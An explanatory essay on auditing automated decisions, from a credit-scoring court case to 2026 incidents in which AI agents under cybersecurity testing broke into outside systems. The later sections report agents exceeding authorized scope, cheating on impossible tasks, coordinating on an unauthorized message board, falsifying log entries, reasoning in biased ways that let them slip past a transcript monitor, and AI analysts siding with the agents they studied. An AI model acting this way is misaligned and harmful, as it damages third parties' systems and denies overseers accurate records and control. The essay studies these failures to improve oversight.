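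Anyone who can run the scoring program on altered data can work out such answers without looking inside it. But establishing what the company actually did requires a record of the original run. CK had a good score, but the refusal implied a bad one. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that if the two results differed, the company had to explain the difference.

The company had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company claiming this must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Different readers can therefore get different levels of detail. The Vienna court had also wanted to use such access to check whether the explanation was true. The ruling covers only how to balance the interests involved, but an authority that holds the formula is well placed to make that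 check.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives people a similar right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the decision's main elements. The GDPR right applies when software alone makes the decision, though Richard de la Tour notes that an earlier judgment counts a credit score as such a decision if another company relies heavily on it. Article 86 also applies when a person bases the decision on an AI system's output, but only for certain high-risk systems, including most that assess creditworthiness. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the right, so it would add little for CK.

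A trace of the AI system could not by itself satisfy Article 86, because the trace ends at the output. It does not show whether the employee who received a score followed it, ignored it or never looked at it.

### Finding an improper factor

Suppose the law forbids the lender from considering the applicant's district. Rerunning the program with a different district results in approval, which shows that the refusal depended on the district.

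Now suppose she earns €20,000. She gets 15 points, and without the penalty she would get 30, which is still too few. The district lowered her score but did not cause the refusal. Whether she has a complaint depends on whether the law forbids any use of the district or only refusals that depend on it. The −15 in the trace shows that the district was used, and a rerun without the penalty shows whether the refusal depended on it.

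A ban on any use of a factor would be hard to apply to a neural network, since almost everything in the input enters some sum. The overseer would have to determine how much the factor affected the result, which again requires comparing runs. If the system picks tokens at random, each side of the comparison needs many runs.

Reruns can also miss an improper factor if other data stand in for it. Suppose a lender's network never receives an applicant's nationality but can derive it from her name and address. Investigators then have no nationality entry to change. They would have to use traces from many applicants, followed by interventions, to find out whether the network represents nationality internally and whether its decision depends on that representation. Finding the information in the activations is not enough, because the small network's activations showed which input was larger even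 though its output did not depend on that.

### What the system was trying to do

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Each agent was a language model that worked on a long task by issuing commands and reading the results. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports what outside investigators concluded after six days at OpenAI.

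The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript logged an agent's actions and its chain of thought, which is the text a model writes to itself as it works. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on an unauthorized message board. Their report mentions no recorded activations. They could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had shut off access to it, even for its own researchers.

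Their explanation is about the agents' aims and beliefs. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible to solve in the permitted way, so they looked for ways to cheat. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, adds that some agents gave other reasons, such as finding a solution to their own task.

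The agents were wrong to believe that OpenAI was checking transcripts in this way, and they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Their belief explains why they kept going, which a list of their commands would not. A trace alone might show that an agent expected such a check, but not that the check did not exist.

This explanation relies heavily on what the agents wrote, which is a weakness. With a runnable model, the investigators could have told a copy of an agent that nobody would read its transcript and seen whether it still joined the attack. OpenAI also limited the inquiry to certain dates and questions, excluding how the behavior arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

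Anthropic could run such experiments when it investigated its own models. In four incidents, Claude models entered outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the incidents known at the time as closer to operational failures than to misconduct by the models. The models had kept describing the internet as a simulation, so they seemed to have attacked real targets by mistake.

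In September, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion, saying it should not have inferred what Claude believed solely from what Claude said. It had since combined four methods: reading the chain of thought, asking the model questions partway through a transcript, examining its activations, and editing a transcript and having the model continue from there.

The most serious incident involved a model called Claude Mythos 5. The researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model saw the same evidence but discounted it, and clearly identified it as coming from real systems in only about 1% of its steps.

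The researchers then went back to the point where the model was about to commit to its harmful plan and strengthened the signs that the target was real. The share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without the stronger signs. If it had attacked only because it thought everything was simulated, it should have stopped more often once it had doubts. An explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from carrying out the original plan, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

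In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 openly wrote that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Editing its transcript gave a very different result.

| Change to the transcript | Runs in which Opus 4.7 engaged with the real company's systems |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| More evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
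| A firm note from the user forbidding access | 0% |

Opus 4.7's behavior depended on whether it had permission, not on whether the company was real. Anthropic summarizes the misconduct across the incidents as recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way favored continuing.

A trace would be most useful for deciding whether Mythos 5 doubted its own account. Anthropic used a tool to turn the model's activations into text at each of the 234 steps where its reasoning mentioned a simulation. At 19% of those steps, the text indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because such tools produce some false text.

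### What would prevent a repeat

Any of several changes could have prevented the incidents. Anthropic believes, for example, that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. That is a good explanation for someone who only wants to stop these tests from causing harm, and it identifies an easy repair. But other barriers will fail, so the company also wants to know why its models behaved badly after this one failed.

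Better instructions would not have reliably fixed the problem. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier.

The researchers also looked for a cause in training and found no single one, but they did find a change that helped. Starting from a version of Mythos 5 partway through training, they trained another model with more tasks designed to teach it when to stop, such as impossible tasks that rewarded it for giving up. This model averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, while the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. Anthropic had removed early versions of such tasks from the training of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now calls the removal a mistake.

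Engineers can learn from this result what to change, but not what the change does inside the network. That is enough for many repairs. They need a trace if they want to remove the tendency by editing the weights, or if they suspect that training has taught the model to sound less biased without changing how it decides.

In the OpenAI case, some changes are obvious from the transcripts. The test's makers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the permitted way, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given such tasks. Removing those tasks would remove much of the motive. But METR could not determine which change to the training would make agents accept failure, because OpenAI had excluded that question from the inquiry.

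### Behavior on untested inputs

In one of Anthropic's transcripts, an unreleased research model recognized the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped its attack. When researchers replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. Someone with only a complete trace of the original run could not tell how unusual that decision was, and might conclude that the model behaves well once it understands the situation.

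A general description of what went wrong can suggest where else to look. If Mythos 5 tends to ignore limits when a task has no permitted solution, it should also do so outside cybersecurity. Anthropic tested this with ordinary programming and data tasks that were impossible within the simulated limits, and Mythos 5 tried to get past them about 60% of the time. A description of the attack itself, however detailed, would not have suggested this test.

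Behavioral tests can't always show what a model would do in a real setting. In simulated versions of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models did this only after correctly saying that their surroundings were fake, so the test doesn't show what they would do if they thought the surroundings were real. Nobody can safely find out by letting them attack real systems.

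Researchers can try to build more convincing simulations, but a capable model may still notice them. Researchers would gain more from knowing how the model represents whether its surroundings are real, and how its decisions depend on that representation. They could then set the representation to "real" inside a safe test. This would be an interchange intervention, with the usual risk of choosing the wrong variable. It is also the clearest case in which overseers need experimental access to a model's activations as well as its transcripts.

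### When the higher-level story is wrong

Short explanations caused problems in all three cases. CK received a score that did not fit the decision. Anthropic published an account of its models' beliefs that it later withdrew. METR used AI agents to analyze transcripts too long for people to read, and found that these analysts often sided with the agents they were studying. One analyst described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents on the message board.

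A model's false account of its situation can mislead an automated monitor. Anthropic tested one that reads transcripts and flags dangerous behavior. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Overseers should not ignore what models say about their reasons. With the unreleased research model, the actions alone did not raise an alarm, and the same monitor detected the harm only because the model mentioned it in its reasoning. An overseer who checked only one kind of record would have missed one of the two incidents.

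The records can be false too. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, so that the log showed one command while the machine ran another. All the cases it found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. A trace of the network would not have solved this problem, because it records the text that the model wrote and received whether or not that text is true. To find out what happened on the machine, overseers need a separate log that the agents cannot alter.

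In these inquiries, investigators usually checked an explanation against a transcript or an experiment, and seldom against a trace in the strict sense. The trace does contain everything the model itself contributed, so someone who regards it as the ideal explanation could blame this only on today's poor tools. But even with better tools, investigators would have to propose what a doubt about the simulation looks like in the activations before they could use the trace and the runnable model to test that proposal.

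### Keeping several linked levels

If each level of description can mislead and is useful for different questions, overseers do best to keep several levels and link them, so that readers can find where to check a claim at the level below. For an AI agent, the levels might be a short account of what it was trying to do, the experiments that support the account, the transcripts, and enough information to recompute the activations.

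Both inquiries did some of this. Anthropic numbers the steps in its transcripts, quotes the model's reasoning by step, and has released the whole Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its interpretation. METR checked how complete its records were by choosing 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that sent each one. It concluded that its records covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the days it examined most closely.

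Causal abstraction would provide a stricter link, and Anthropic's edited transcripts are an informal version of its test. If the model attacked because it thought it was in a simulation, stronger doubts about that should have reduced the attacks, but in the experiment they did not.

All this is expensive. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days, and its AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages that people then had to judge. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident. It then ran a simple search over 481 million and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. Reviewing only the transcripts that a search flags keeps the cost down, but the review can't catch anything the search misses.

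Traces would take much more space to store than transcripts, but overseers may not have to keep the traces. Suppose METR's 1,300 transcripts average five million tokens each. By Ong and colleagues' figures for a model with 70 billion weights, the last layer's activations alone would fill about 106 terabytes. Their compressed record for checking reruns would take about 52 gigabytes, and someone with the transcripts and the weights could recompute the full activations when needed.

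Lower-level descriptions can also expose private information and company secrets. The expert in CK's case would have shown her the credit profiles of at least 25 other people so that she could check her score. To protect its secrets, OpenAI could remove confidential details from METR's report. Giving the lower levels only to a court, an authority or an outside evaluator reduces the risk of exposure, but everyone else then has to trust whoever reads them.

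More detail can also make people worse at noticing errors, as it did when participants saw the formula of a model that priced apartments. This is a reason to give most readers the short account and keep the details for those with a specific question to check.

For AI agents, the hardest risk to judge may be that of keeping a dangerous model runnable. OpenAI had good reason to shut off the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But Anthropic learned that its first explanation was wrong by experimenting on a model it could still run, and nobody can test METR's explanation that way while the model stays off. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the model, so if it has kept the weights, it could still let investigators run those experiments in isolation.
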